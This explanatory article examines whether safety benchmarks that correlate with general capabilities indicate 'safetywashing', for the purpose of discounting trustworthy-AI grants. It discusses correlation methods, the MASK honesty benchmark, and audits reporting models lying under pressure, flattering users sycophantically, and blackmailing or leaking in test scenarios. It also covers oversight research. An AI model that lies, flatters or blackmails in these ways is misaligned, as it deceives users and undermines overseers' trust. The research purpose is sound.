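# Correlation with general capabilities as a test for discounting trustworthy-AI research

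## What the test says and where it came from

Correlation with general capabilities is a test that some AI safety researchers apply to their own field. They check whether the AI systems that score well on a measure of safety are simply the more capable ones overall. If so, they doubt that the measure tracks safety. The test grew out of advice to researchers about choosing projects, but it also matters for estimates of public spending on AI safety. Governments fund a lot of research on making AI reliable, fair and explainable, and anyone making such an estimate has to decide how much of that research to count.

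Suppose an analyst has a list of such grants. One pays a university group to make image classifiers withstand tampered pictures, and another pays for language models that state their confidence accurately. Governments occasionally label money as safety funding. In October 2026, for example, the UK pledged an extra £120 million to its AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Most research grants carry no such label. In *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, sorted by hand a sample of 500 grants that the National Science Foundation's computing directorate made in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. It estimated that roughly 10 to 15% of the AI money each year went to projects whose main aim was trustworthy AI. With partial aims included, the figure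 over the five years was about 18%. If a project beat a benchmark with a method that was also easier to interpret, the Federation classified its main aim as capabilities and its secondary aim as interpretability, and it admits that many such decisions were judgment calls. To discount that project, counting less than its full value as safety spending, an analyst needs a reason for the size of the discount.

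*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual US definition of trustworthy AI. Under this definition, a trustworthy system is valid, reliable, safe, secure, explainable and accountable, and it protects privacy and limits harmful bias. NIST, which is now revising the framework, treats validity and reliability as the base for the other qualities and lists accuracy among the things that contribute to validity. So a model that gets more answers right is, other things equal, more trustworthy, which means that trustworthiness and capability overlap to some extent by definition.

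"General capabilities" means a model's broad knowledge, reasoning and task accuracy. Researchers measure both these capabilities and safety properties with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. If the correlation compares ranks, a value of 1 (which some papers write as 100%) means that both benchmarks rank the models in the same order. A value near 0 means that the two orderings are mostly unrelated, and a negative value means that models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank low on the other.

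### The 2022 argument

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, set out the reasoning behind the test. They are concerned with existential risk, which is risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, and they start from the premise that intelligence can help or harm. A more intelligent model avoids more mistakes, but it can also do more damage if somebody directs it maliciously or if it acts destructively on its own. They draw on an old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind. A better score on a safety metric therefore lowers total risk only if all else stays equal, which is often not the case.

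Hendrycks and Mazeika give examples of capabilities work that improves safety and safety work that improves capabilities. Pretraining, in which developers train a model on a large general dataset before its particular task, makes models both more accurate and more robust. Developers who train language models on people's preferences may have safety in mind, but users prefer smarter models, so the training tends to make models more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (stating confidence that matches how often one is right) and honesty. They advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty, because accuracy is a general capability. They therefore split this line of research rather than reject all of it because one part overlaps with capabilities.

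The argument centers on a chart of three models, with general capabilities on one axis and a safety metric on the other. A researcher starts from model A and wants a better safety score. Models B and C both have the better score, but B is only as capable as A, while C is more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika call C's extra capability a capabilities externality, meaning a gain in general capability that is a side effect of safety research. They say that C's effect on overall safety is less clear than B's, but not that C is worse than A or that capabilities are bad in themselves.

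Unlike C, model B shows differential progress, which means it improves safety by more than general capability growth would have. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that among ordinary models each extra point of accuracy comes with one extra point on the safety metric, and that model A has an accuracy of 75 and a safety score of 60. Model B, at 75 and 65, has gained five safety points that the trend does not explain. Model C, at 80 and 65, has gained only what the trend predicts from its accuracy. A fourth model, at 78 and 65, owes three of its five extra safety points to the trend and two to the researcher's method. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not draw this fourth model, but a fair amount of real research probably resembles it. Counting a grant either in full or not at all looks least reasonable for research of this kind.

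The data in the paper behind the test concern anomaly detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike those a model trained on. Among ordinary image classifiers, higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, goes with better anomaly detection. But the paper's chart also shows that researchers can improve detection without a substantial capabilities externality. The paper's own example therefore shows that differential progress is possible on a safety metric that correlates with capability, so a high correlation doesn't prove that work on a benchmark cannot be safety work.

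The practical advice is for researchers to measure and report both how much a method improves its safety metric and how it affects measures that correlate with general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari reward. More cautious researchers can aim for almost no effect on capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but they give no formula, and it is hard to see how a single one could work, because anomaly detection and game scores have no common unit. An analyst can therefore use the advice to see which way a method moved a model, but not to calculate a percentage to apply to a grant.

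The argument also depends on the premise about existential risk more than one might notice. People can accept the picture and still disagree about what model C is worth. Someone who worries that very capable systems could escape control would see its added capability as a possible drawback, but an agency that wants fewer errors from hospital software may see it simply as a benefit.

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned the advice into a questionnaire for researchers, the x-risk sheet. Six of its fifteen questions deal with the balance between safety and capabilities. One of these, headed "Correlation With General Aptitude", is whether general cognitive ability or educational attainment strongly predicts the skill under study in people. The reasoning is that humans are the general intelligences we already have, so if clever and well-educated people are reliably better at some task, more intelligent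 machines may well be too. They call the answer "some evidence" and warn on the sheet that no individual answer is decisive.

The warning is needed because a line of research can have a capabilities externality even when the skill it studies doesn't correlate with general aptitude in humans. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) filled in a version of the sheet for their work on training AI agents with feedback from human teachers whose expertise varies. They answered "No" on general aptitude, but they also conceded that reward modelling, the technique they hoped to improve (it trains a model to predict which behaviour people prefer), had already raised capabilities on several tasks, including natural language generation.

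### Correlation across models, and the fixed-model test

Two different procedures now go by the name of checking a safety result against capabilities, and they can disagree.

One version of the test compares many models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, gave each model a capability score, a single number that summarises its results on several capability benchmarks. They then computed each safety benchmark's capability correlation, which is the rank correlation across models between the capability score and the safety score, with higher safety scores meaning safer. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with capability. "Safetywashing" is their name for the abuse they feared, which is presenting an improvement in general capability as progress in safety.

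They also urged anyone who builds a new safety benchmark to publish its correlation with capabilities, and some later work does. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' inclination towards unsafe actions, reports a Pearson correlation (calculated from scores, not ranks) of about 0.10 between safety and a model's standing on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had used an earlier form of that leaderboard as a safety benchmark, for alignment with human preferences, so the line between a safety measure and a capability measure is partly a choice by whoever runs the test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, repeats the cross-model comparison and finds that models with similar capability scores differ in safety from one developer to another.

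The fixed-model test, which Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended in 2022, applies a method to one model and measures the change in both the model's safety metric and its general performance. It evaluates the method, whereas a capability correlation is calculated for a benchmark across a particular set of models.

The cross-model and fixed-model tests can give different results for the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probabilities a model assigns and the actual outcomes. Both accuracy and good calibration improve a model's score. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score tracks accuracy very closely across many models, but they acknowledge that it may isolate calibration well enough when researchers compare calibration techniques on a single model. A grant might fund a technique that adjusts a model's stated confidence without changing its answers. The cross-model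 test would class the technique's metric as a capability metric, but by the fixed-model test the technique improves calibration without changing accuracy, which puts it in the same category as model B.

Ren and colleagues prefer to compare across models because they doubt that a norm of holding the model constant would last. Researchers may agree to it at first, but once a benchmark is popular they face strong pressure to raise scores the easy way, by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues cite early research on robustness to corrupted images, where the first metrics controlled for capability and later work drifted away from them. This is a good argument about which benchmarks a field should adopt, but a much weaker one against a fixed-model result that someone has measured and reported.

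### A benchmark, a problem and a grant

Writers who use the test tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the safety benchmark adds little information. If it ranks models in nearly the same order as the capability score does, a reader who knows the capability score learns little from the safety ranking. For the models tested, a high correlation supports this claim almost directly. Ren and colleagues claim slightly more when they write that such a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes".

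A second claim is that the underlying problem will fade as models improve. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a companion post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that highly correlated safety issues "will shrink in importance as capabilities inevitably improve". This forecast holds only if the correlation lasts and the benchmark captures the problem that people care about. The post concedes in a footnote that either condition can fail. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, seemed to track scale less closely among weaker models than among later ones. In the comments, adamk agreed that the correlations do not establish a causal link and described them as a "practical starting point" for researchers and funders.

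There is also the claim that a grant for work on such a benchmark should not count as safety spending, which nobody in this literature has shown. Ren and colleagues warn only that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. That is plausible, but they offer no data on grants. adamk and colleagues say that properties which improve with scale can be left to capabilities researchers, which is advice about future funding and does not settle how to classify money an agency has already spent. The US National Science Foundation came closer in a 2023 funding call that ruled out proposals whose safety benefit is mainly a by-product of better standard performance, but that rule depends on how a project works and does not mention a benchmark's correlation.

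Discounting a grant because a benchmark correlates with general capabilities requires several further premises. The researchers must be aiming at that benchmark, or at something that behaves like it. Their method must raise the score by improving general capability, as model C does, rather than as model B does. And the analyst must have decided to count grants by their effects, whereas the Federation of American Scientists sorted them by the aims stated in titles and abstracts. Successful safety research can also raise the correlation. The ideal, according to adamk and colleagues, is to find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capabilities, so that every stronger model is also a safer one. If safety researchers achieve this, an analyst who discounts their grants because of the resulting correlation penalises them for their success.

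So the inference from "this benchmark tracks capability" to "this grant is not safety spending" needs its own support. The following sections test that inference, beginning with how Ren and colleagues computed their correlations.

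## Computing a benchmark's capability correlation, and the 2024 results

Ren and colleagues published their method in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The method gives each safety benchmark a single number, which is simple enough to calculate by hand for a few models. Choosing the models and tests requires the most judgment.

### From test scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues started with twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU (a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge), MedQA (medical exam questions), GSM8K and MATH (school and competition mathematics), and several tests of everyday reasoning. They used 27 base models, which have learned only to continue text, and separately 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. All were open models from 2023 and 2024, in families such as Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Falcon. The main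 analysis left out closed models, partly because outsiders have trouble obtaining the probabilities they assign to possible answers. In an appendix, Ren and colleagues added GPT-4o using ten of the twelve benchmarks, and it scored clearly above every open model.

The scores form a matrix, B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Some benchmarks are harder than others or spread the models more widely, so Ren and colleagues standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A score of 1 then means one standard deviation above the models' average, whether the benchmark is MMLU or MATH.

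The next task is to turn each model's twelve numbers into one. A plain average would give every benchmark equal weight. Ren and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the weights that make the weighted totals differ as much as possible from model to model. These weights are the first principal component, PC1, and a model's capability score is its weighted total:

capability score of model *i* = (B · PC1)ᵢ

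Benchmarks that correlate strongly with the others receive more weight. When a reader of the companion post by adamk and colleagues asked why this was better than a plain average, adamk said the weighting was more principled but suspected that plain averages would give very similar results.

The first component captures 78.3% of the variance in benchmark results among base models and 70.8% among chat models. The capability score leaves out the remaining variance, which might include a model's unusual strength in mathematics. Scores for chat models range from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B and are meaningful only relative to one another. Size does not fully determine the score, since Llama-3 8B scores almost as high as Llama-2 70B (1.10 against 1.21) with about a ninth of the parameters.

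Ren and colleagues then test the same models on a safety benchmark and reverse its score if higher would mean less safe, so that the proportion of successful attacks, for example, becomes the proportion of failed ones. For the capability correlation they use Spearman's rank formula, which, if there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

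They also repeat this last step with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in place of the capability score. When a developer has not published this number, they estimate it as six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would come to about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They obtain estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models. The compute correlation is a useful check because it does not depend on anyone's choice of capability benchmarks, but it is hardly independent of the capability score, since compute and that score have a rank correlation of 96.5% among the base models.

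### An example with six models

Suppose six models have capability ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, where 6 is the most capable, and a safety benchmark ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 and 6, where 6 is the safest. Only the two middle models' ranks differ, each by 1, so Σd² is 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94, or 94%.

Suppose another benchmark ranks the same models 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3. The differences are 3, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 3, their squares sum to 32, and ρ = 1 − 192/210 = 0.09. The least capable model ranks third for safety, and the most capable ranks fourth. Predicting safety from the capability ranking would be almost perfect on the 94% benchmark but little better than guessing on this one.

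However, a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. The scores behind the 94% ranking could run from 20 to 80 or from 60.0 to 60.5, and the correlation would be the same. Training a larger model can add many points in the first case but only half a point in the second, where a safety method that adds five points would be easy to notice.

For this reason Ren and colleagues say that a benchmark lends itself to safetywashing when it has both a high correlation and a high slope, meaning that the safety score climbs steeply as capability rises. They never define the slope in their methods. A commenter on the companion post pointed out that the slope adds little to the correlation except the spread of the safety scores, because the slope of an ordinary regression line equals the Pearson correlation times the ratio of the spread of the safety scores to the spread of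 the capability scores. adamk largely agreed and admitted that the team had not thought closely about which measure was better. adamk said that a small spread usually, but not always, leaves room for targeted methods to show their effect. The spread can also be small because most models already score around 100%, as they did on MoralChoice, a test of moral judgment, and no method can show much improvement there.

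An analyst measuring differential progress needs the slope more than the correlation, because the slope gives the trend to subtract before crediting a method. The paper tabulates correlations but not slopes.

### How high a correlation has to be

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low and offer two comparisons for a high one. Scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Among the chat models, the capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. Ren and colleagues argue that a safety benchmark that correlates with capability about that strongly is not very distinct from capability.

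The 67.5% standard is too low. It comes from pairs of single tests, each with its own quirks and noise, whereas Ren and colleagues compare a safety benchmark with a score that combines twelve tests. Combining tests averages out much of the noise, so correlations with the combined score tend to be higher. By the figures in the paper's appendix, the twelve capability benchmarks correlate with the capability score at about 83% on average among chat models, from 61.5% for MATH to 89.7% for MedQA. That average is too high a standard, because each benchmark is itself part of the score. A fair standard probably lies between 67.5% and 83%, so a safety benchmark with a correlation in the low sixties is less obviously a capability test than the paper suggests.

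Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. A correlation of 40% corresponds to 16% of the variation, 62% to about 38%, and 89% to about 79%. According to the abstract of the conference version, capability largely explains the variance on many safety benchmarks. That is a fair description of the benchmarks with correlations near 89%, but not of those near 62%.

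### The results

The table gives the paper's main figures except those for robustness and calibration, where values were high or low depending on the test or metric. The last column shows the correlation with training compute among chat models. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capability, chat models | Capability, base models | Compute, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
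| Chatbot Arena | People's votes between two answers | 62.1% | – | 61.5% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded by a language model | 78.7% | 64.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 80.4% | 77.2% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 88.8% | 90.5% | 91.6% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% | 83.1% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 70.3% | 81.6% |
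| MACHIAVELLI, utility score | Avoiding harm in text adventure games | −49.9% | −48.3% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −65.6% | −66.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% | 30.8% | −17.5% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering once the text gives the facts | 76.8% | 83.6% | – |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not preferring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% | −31.6% | 2.8% |
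| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% | 14.1% | 34.2% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% | −92.5% | −91.1% |
| WMDP, chemical security | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −81.1% | −90.8% | −83.0% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −86.0% | −88.4% | −85.7% |

The paper uses Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench to measure what it calls alignment with human preferences. Since users prefer smarter models, a good result on either benchmark is weak evidence of safety. But neither tests whether a capable model would act against its operators' wishes when it mattered, so we can learn very little from the figures about research on that problem. Ren and colleagues make a related point, that these benchmarks miss any dangerous edge cases that persist as models improve. The results differ for obedience to explicit rules. IFEval, which tests simple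 instructions such as word counts, correlates at 57.8%, but on RuLES, which tests whether models keep to stated rules, the correlation falls from 41.6% in the basic scenarios to 16.1% in those where a user tries to trick the model into breaking the rules.

Truthfulness research has no single capability correlation, because the result depends heavily on which test is used and how it is scored. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has a correlation of 81.2%. Ren and colleagues also had the models write their own answers, which GPT-4o graded. When the answers were scored only for truth, the correlation among chat models was 32.8%. It rose to 72.9% when answers also had to be informative, which stops a model from doing well by saying "I have no comment". For HaluEval, which tests whether models recognise made-up content, the correlation ranges from 18.4% on the question-answering part to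 89% on the dialogue part.

In machine ethics, Ren and colleagues tentatively distinguish moral knowledge from moral propensities. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, which more knowledgeable models do better. MACHIAVELLI places a model in text-based adventure games and records how much harm it does and how much power it seeks. More capable models did somewhat worse on it, although scores differed little between models. Ren and colleagues warn readers not to rely on this distinction without measuring each benchmark's correlation with general capabilities. Even within ETHICS, whose five parts all test moral knowledge, the correlations among chat models range from 38.8% for deontology (duties and exemptions from them) to 75.0% for utilitarianism. Only deontology counts as low by the 40% rule.

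BBQ is the clearest example of a benchmark that combines two different tests. Suppose a short text mentions a grandfather and a grandson in a phone shop and asks which of them was bad with technology. The ambiguous version leaves out the answer, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. The disambiguated version includes the answer, so it mainly tests reading comprehension. The disambiguated part correlates with capability at 76.8% and the ambiguous part at −37.3%. BBQ's creators included the disambiguated questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind reported the disambiguated results as a safety metric for its Gemma models. This is one of the paper's few documented cases of the practice it warns about. An analyst who reads only that a project "improves results on BBQ" cannot tell which part improved.

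The correlations for bias are low, and on ambiguous BBQ and CrowS-Pairs the sign changes between base and chat models, in opposite directions on the two. Correlations this low show that capability does not determine how models rank on these benchmarks, but they are poor evidence of a positive or negative relationship between capability and bias.

Ren and colleagues did not cover transparency, anomaly detection or trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) because they said these fields lacked well-established benchmarks. They also list no benchmark for privacy. Their finding that about half of the tested benchmarks correlate highly with general capabilities therefore doesn't cover a large part of the research that a government counts as trustworthy AI, including work on explaining what a model does. The omission of anomaly detection is surprising, since Hendrycks and Mazeika based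 their 2022 argument on it.

### What a negative value means

A negative capability correlation means that the more capable models did worse on safety. On the sycophancy test, they were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. The correlation is nearly the same for base models, so training models to be pleasant assistants cannot be the whole explanation.

Ren and colleagues sometimes call values such as −66.8% low. This is correct on their scale, where anything below 40% is low, but it misleads a reader who takes "low" to mean "unrelated". A benchmark that ranked the six models in the example 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 would have a correlation of −1, and anyone could predict its ranking perfectly from capability.

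WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help somebody build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. More capable models get higher raw scores, which Ren and colleagues reverse to measure safety. The reversed biosecurity score has a capabilities correlation of −87.5%, about as strong as QuALITY's 88.8%. If QuALITY is redundant because it adds little information beyond the capability score, so is WMDP. But developers can't improve a WMDP safety score by building a generally more capable model. Benchmarks with high positive correlations are therefore open to complaints of both redundancy and safetywashing, while those with strongly negative correlations are open only to the first.

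A researcher can raise a safety score that correlates negatively with capabilities by damaging the model, so a higher score doesn't prove that a method is real safety work. The smallest and least capable models, for example, tend to look safest on WMDP because they know little about anything. An analyst still needs the fixed-model test to check that the model lost its hazardous knowledge and kept its other knowledge.

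The sign of a correlation can also change. adamk and colleagues predicted that sycophancy might start to improve with scale, as TruthfulQA scores had. Developers have since trained models to be less sycophantic. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that Grok 4.6 gave up a correct answer for a user's wrong one in 0.04% of cases. This figure comes from an internal test, so it does not update the 2024 correlation, but it suggests that sycophancy, which grew with capability in one generation of models, need not do so in another.

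### Whether GPQA and QuALITY measure oversight

Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can no longer fully judge for themselves. Ren and colleagues use GPQA and QuALITY to represent the field. They find correlations with general capabilities of 77.7% and 88.8%, respectively, and conclude that the field's benchmarks are highly liable to safetywashing.

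One objection is that neither dataset measures oversight. The GPQA paper says the dataset's difficulty should make realistic oversight experiments possible. In such an experiment, a researcher might give a non-expert a question they cannot answer alone, let them consult an AI system that is sometimes wrong, and record how often they reach the right answer. The result of interest is how much the supervision procedure changes that rate. Ren and colleagues instead recorded how many questions each model answered correctly by itself. As expected, stronger models answered more science questions correctly, but this doesn't show whether one way of supervising them works better than another.

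Ren and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They reply that existing evaluations do not separate a safety property from capability, that many oversight methods are in effect ways to raise question-answering scores, and that researchers increasingly use the term "oversight" for step-by-step feedback that improves mathematics. They are right that a paper which reports only a higher GPQA score has not demonstrated better oversight. But to show that the methods are repackaged capability research, they would have to measure some of them, and they only cite two papers on mathematics. The objection succeeds against the two correlations, while their claim about the field is plausible but unproven.

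A more direct test would measure whether an oversight method keeps working as the supervised models grow. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the research group FAR.AI, does this for a method that uses a lie detector while training models on preferences. Its experiments cover Llama-3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion. Each example pairs a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same query. Larger models yielded stronger detectors. This result counts in the method's favor, since supervision is of little use if it fails on the most capable models, but a correlation-based discount would count it against the method.

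Someone classifying grants can therefore learn very little from seeing GPQA named in an abstract. Training a model to answer more of the questions is capability research, but testing whether a non-expert can catch the model's mistakes on them is oversight research, and the 77.7% correlation doesn't apply to it.

### MASK, a test of honesty apart from accuracy

adamk and colleagues advised researchers to build a test that measures honesty alone if truthfulness tests mix honesty with factual accuracy. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the 2024 analysis, followed that advice in *The MASK Benchmark*.

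MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers first ask the model about it neutrally. They put the same question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two related questions. If the answers agree, they treat the result as the model's belief, B. Separately, they give the model a pressure prompt, which a person has written so that a false statement would serve some purpose, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal. What the model then asserts is its statement, S. With T for the true answer, the two measures are

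- a lie, when S differs from B
- an inaccuracy, when B differs from T.

A model is accurate if its beliefs are true and honest if it does not contradict them under pressure, so one that sticks to a false belief is inaccurate but honest. If the model dodges the question or has no consistent belief, the researchers do not count its answer as a lie. In about a quarter of the examples, the prompt itself supplies the relevant facts, so they skip the neutral questions. Another language model decides what each answer asserts. On 150 examples that the researchers also labelled by hand, the automatic verdicts matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

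Ren, Agarwal and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten leading models they highlight, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across the 27 models whose results they could compare with training compute, accuracy had a rank correlation with compute of 87.3%, while honesty, defined as one minus the share of lies, had a correlation of −59.9%. A truthfulness benchmark that combined accuracy and honesty would have hidden this difference.

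Two methods also raised the honesty scores of existing models. A system prompt asking for honest and truthful answers improved the score by 12.2% on Llama-2-7B and 8.8% on Llama-2-13B. Training that pushed the models' internal representations toward honesty improved it by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. Honesty can therefore be improved by methods other than building a more capable model, which is desirable in a target for safety research.

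The −59.9% correlation partly reflects how MASK scores weak models. Llama 3.2 1B lied less often than any other model, in 13.1% of cases, but it was explicitly honest in only 13.9%. In the remaining 73%, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict. Its honesty score on the main metric is 86.9%, against 73.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Counting only the cases in which a model either lied or told the truth reverses the order, with Claude honest in 64% and Llama in about 51%.

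The researchers knew of this problem. When they excluded the cases without a belief, the correlation with compute was still negative but weaker. On a stricter version, which required a model not to lie in any of ten runs of the same prompt, excluding those cases left no correlation. In a comment on the LessWrong post that announced the benchmark, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader compared honesty with accuracy and found a Pearson correlation of −72% using the main metric and −57% when counting only lies and honest answers. The researchers say in the post that they are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse. Their data support this more cautious claim well.

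Results from later models make even the cautious claim doubtful. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, another forum post, compares MASK scores with three capability benchmarks across 24 to 28 models, including newer ones. The correlations are all positive, at 0.15 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, 0.47 with LiveBench, and 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles. The 95% confidence interval includes zero only for Humanity's Last Exam. The original comparison used compute instead of benchmark scores, but it seems more likely that the sign changed because the models did. On the leaderboard that Scale AI's *MASK* page showed in September 2025, the best model avoided lying in about 96% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in its reasoning mode did so in about 95%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model of the same period, did so in 56%. Such a large gap between capable models suggests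 that the difference comes from their developers' training choices.

*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, which previews results for seven newer models, suggests the same. Accuracy still rises with compute. Most of the seven also continue the earlier pattern of honesty falling as compute rises, but two are far more honest than their compute would predict and rank at or near the top for accuracy.

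High MASK scores can also overstate how openly honest a model is. According to Scale AI, evasive answers and missing beliefs make up roughly 25 to 35% of responses across models, so a model that avoids lying 96% of the time may be openly honest in only 60 to 70% of cases. Some responses graded as lies may instead be role-play, such as a false press statement written by a model whose instructions cast it as a spokesperson. xAI changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying, and reports dishonesty rates on that version of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for its successor, Grok 4.6. In defence of the original grading, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o about its statements afterwards, with a prompt meant to take it out of its role. Its answers matched their verdict of honest or dishonest in 83.6% of cases.

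MASK separates honesty from capability, but that does not by itself make it a good measure of the dangers that concern people most. For loss-of-control risk, xAI once made a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK its criterion for releasing a model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of that policy, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a capable system pursues its own goals at great cost to people. Ren and colleagues had already conceded the general point in 2024, writing that a low correlation with capability does not necessarily reflect a benchmark's quality.

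## Checking whether a correlation can be relied on

Ren and colleagues give their correlations to a tenth of a percentage point, but their main tables show no margins of error. Before using one of these figures to discount a grant, an analyst should ask how much it would change with other models or another way of scoring the same test, and whether something other than capability could have produced it.

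### Sample size

The main results rest on 26 chat models. The correlation in so small a set can differ a good deal from the one in a much larger set of similar models. The usual way to estimate the margin of error is to convert the correlation r to a scale on which errors are roughly symmetrical, add and subtract the margin there, and convert back. For a rank correlation across n models, the formulas are

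z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

standard error of z ≈ √((1 + r²/2) / (n − 3))

With r = 0.40 and n = 26, z is 0.424 and its standard error is √(1.08/23), or 0.217. The 95% interval for z is 0.424 ± 1.96 × 0.217, or about 0.00 to 0.85. Converting this back to a correlation gives an interval of roughly 0.0 to 0.7.

If a benchmark's measured correlation is 0.40, the threshold below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low, the true correlation could be zero or higher than the 62.1% they found for Chatbot Arena. The same formula gives an interval of −0.67 to 0.03 for the −37.3% on ambiguous BBQ, so even the sign is uncertain. The intervals are much narrower for the highest correlations. For QuALITY, at 88.8%, the interval is 0.73 to 0.96. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident about correlations at the two ends of the scale but not about those in the middle. Narrowing the margin around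 0.40 to 0.1 in either direction would take about 300 models.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats every model as independent. Several of the 26 are different sizes of the same model, such as Qwen-1.5, and share training data and methods, so the set provides less information than 26 unrelated models would.

### The choice of models

*Safety, or Just Capability?*, a 2026 audit by Wang, Han and colleagues, shows how much the choice of models matters. They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 and compared the results with scores on MMLU and GPQA. In one of the four, R-Judge, a model labels 571 records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe. The model's specificity is the share of safe records that it labels correctly.

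R-Judge specificity had a rank correlation with MMLU of 0.85 across the first nine models, but 0.16 across twenty. On Ren and colleagues' scale, it went from a near-duplicate of a capability test to a clearly distinct measure, although the benchmark and scoring had not changed.

The formula above gives an interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.0 for the nine-model figure and −0.3 to 0.6 for the twenty-model figure. The intervals overlap, so chance in the selection of the first set may fully explain the difference. But the formula is for models drawn at random, and researchers tend to start with the ones they can easily run.

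The audit also produced a false trade-off. Among seven models, those with high specificity on R-Judge tended to do badly on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64, but among 18 models it was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with all 18, leaving out one developer's models gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on which developer was left out. A correlation that depends on one developer's models is a poor basis for discounting research, and anyone with the scores can check for this in minutes.

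A correlation can also change when newer models are added. Among 21 models tested in fictional scenarios that gave them a reason to blackmail someone or leak information, the more capable ones behaved somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety). Among 19 models added in July 2026, the correlation was +0.07, and for all 40 together it was −0.16. The interval for the change includes zero, so the audit doesn't establish that newer models differ.

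### The choice of score

R-Judge's official score is F1 rather than specificity. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe. On the same twenty models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, against 0.16 for specificity. An analyst who saw only one of these figures would reach opposite conclusions about R-Judge depending on which one it was.

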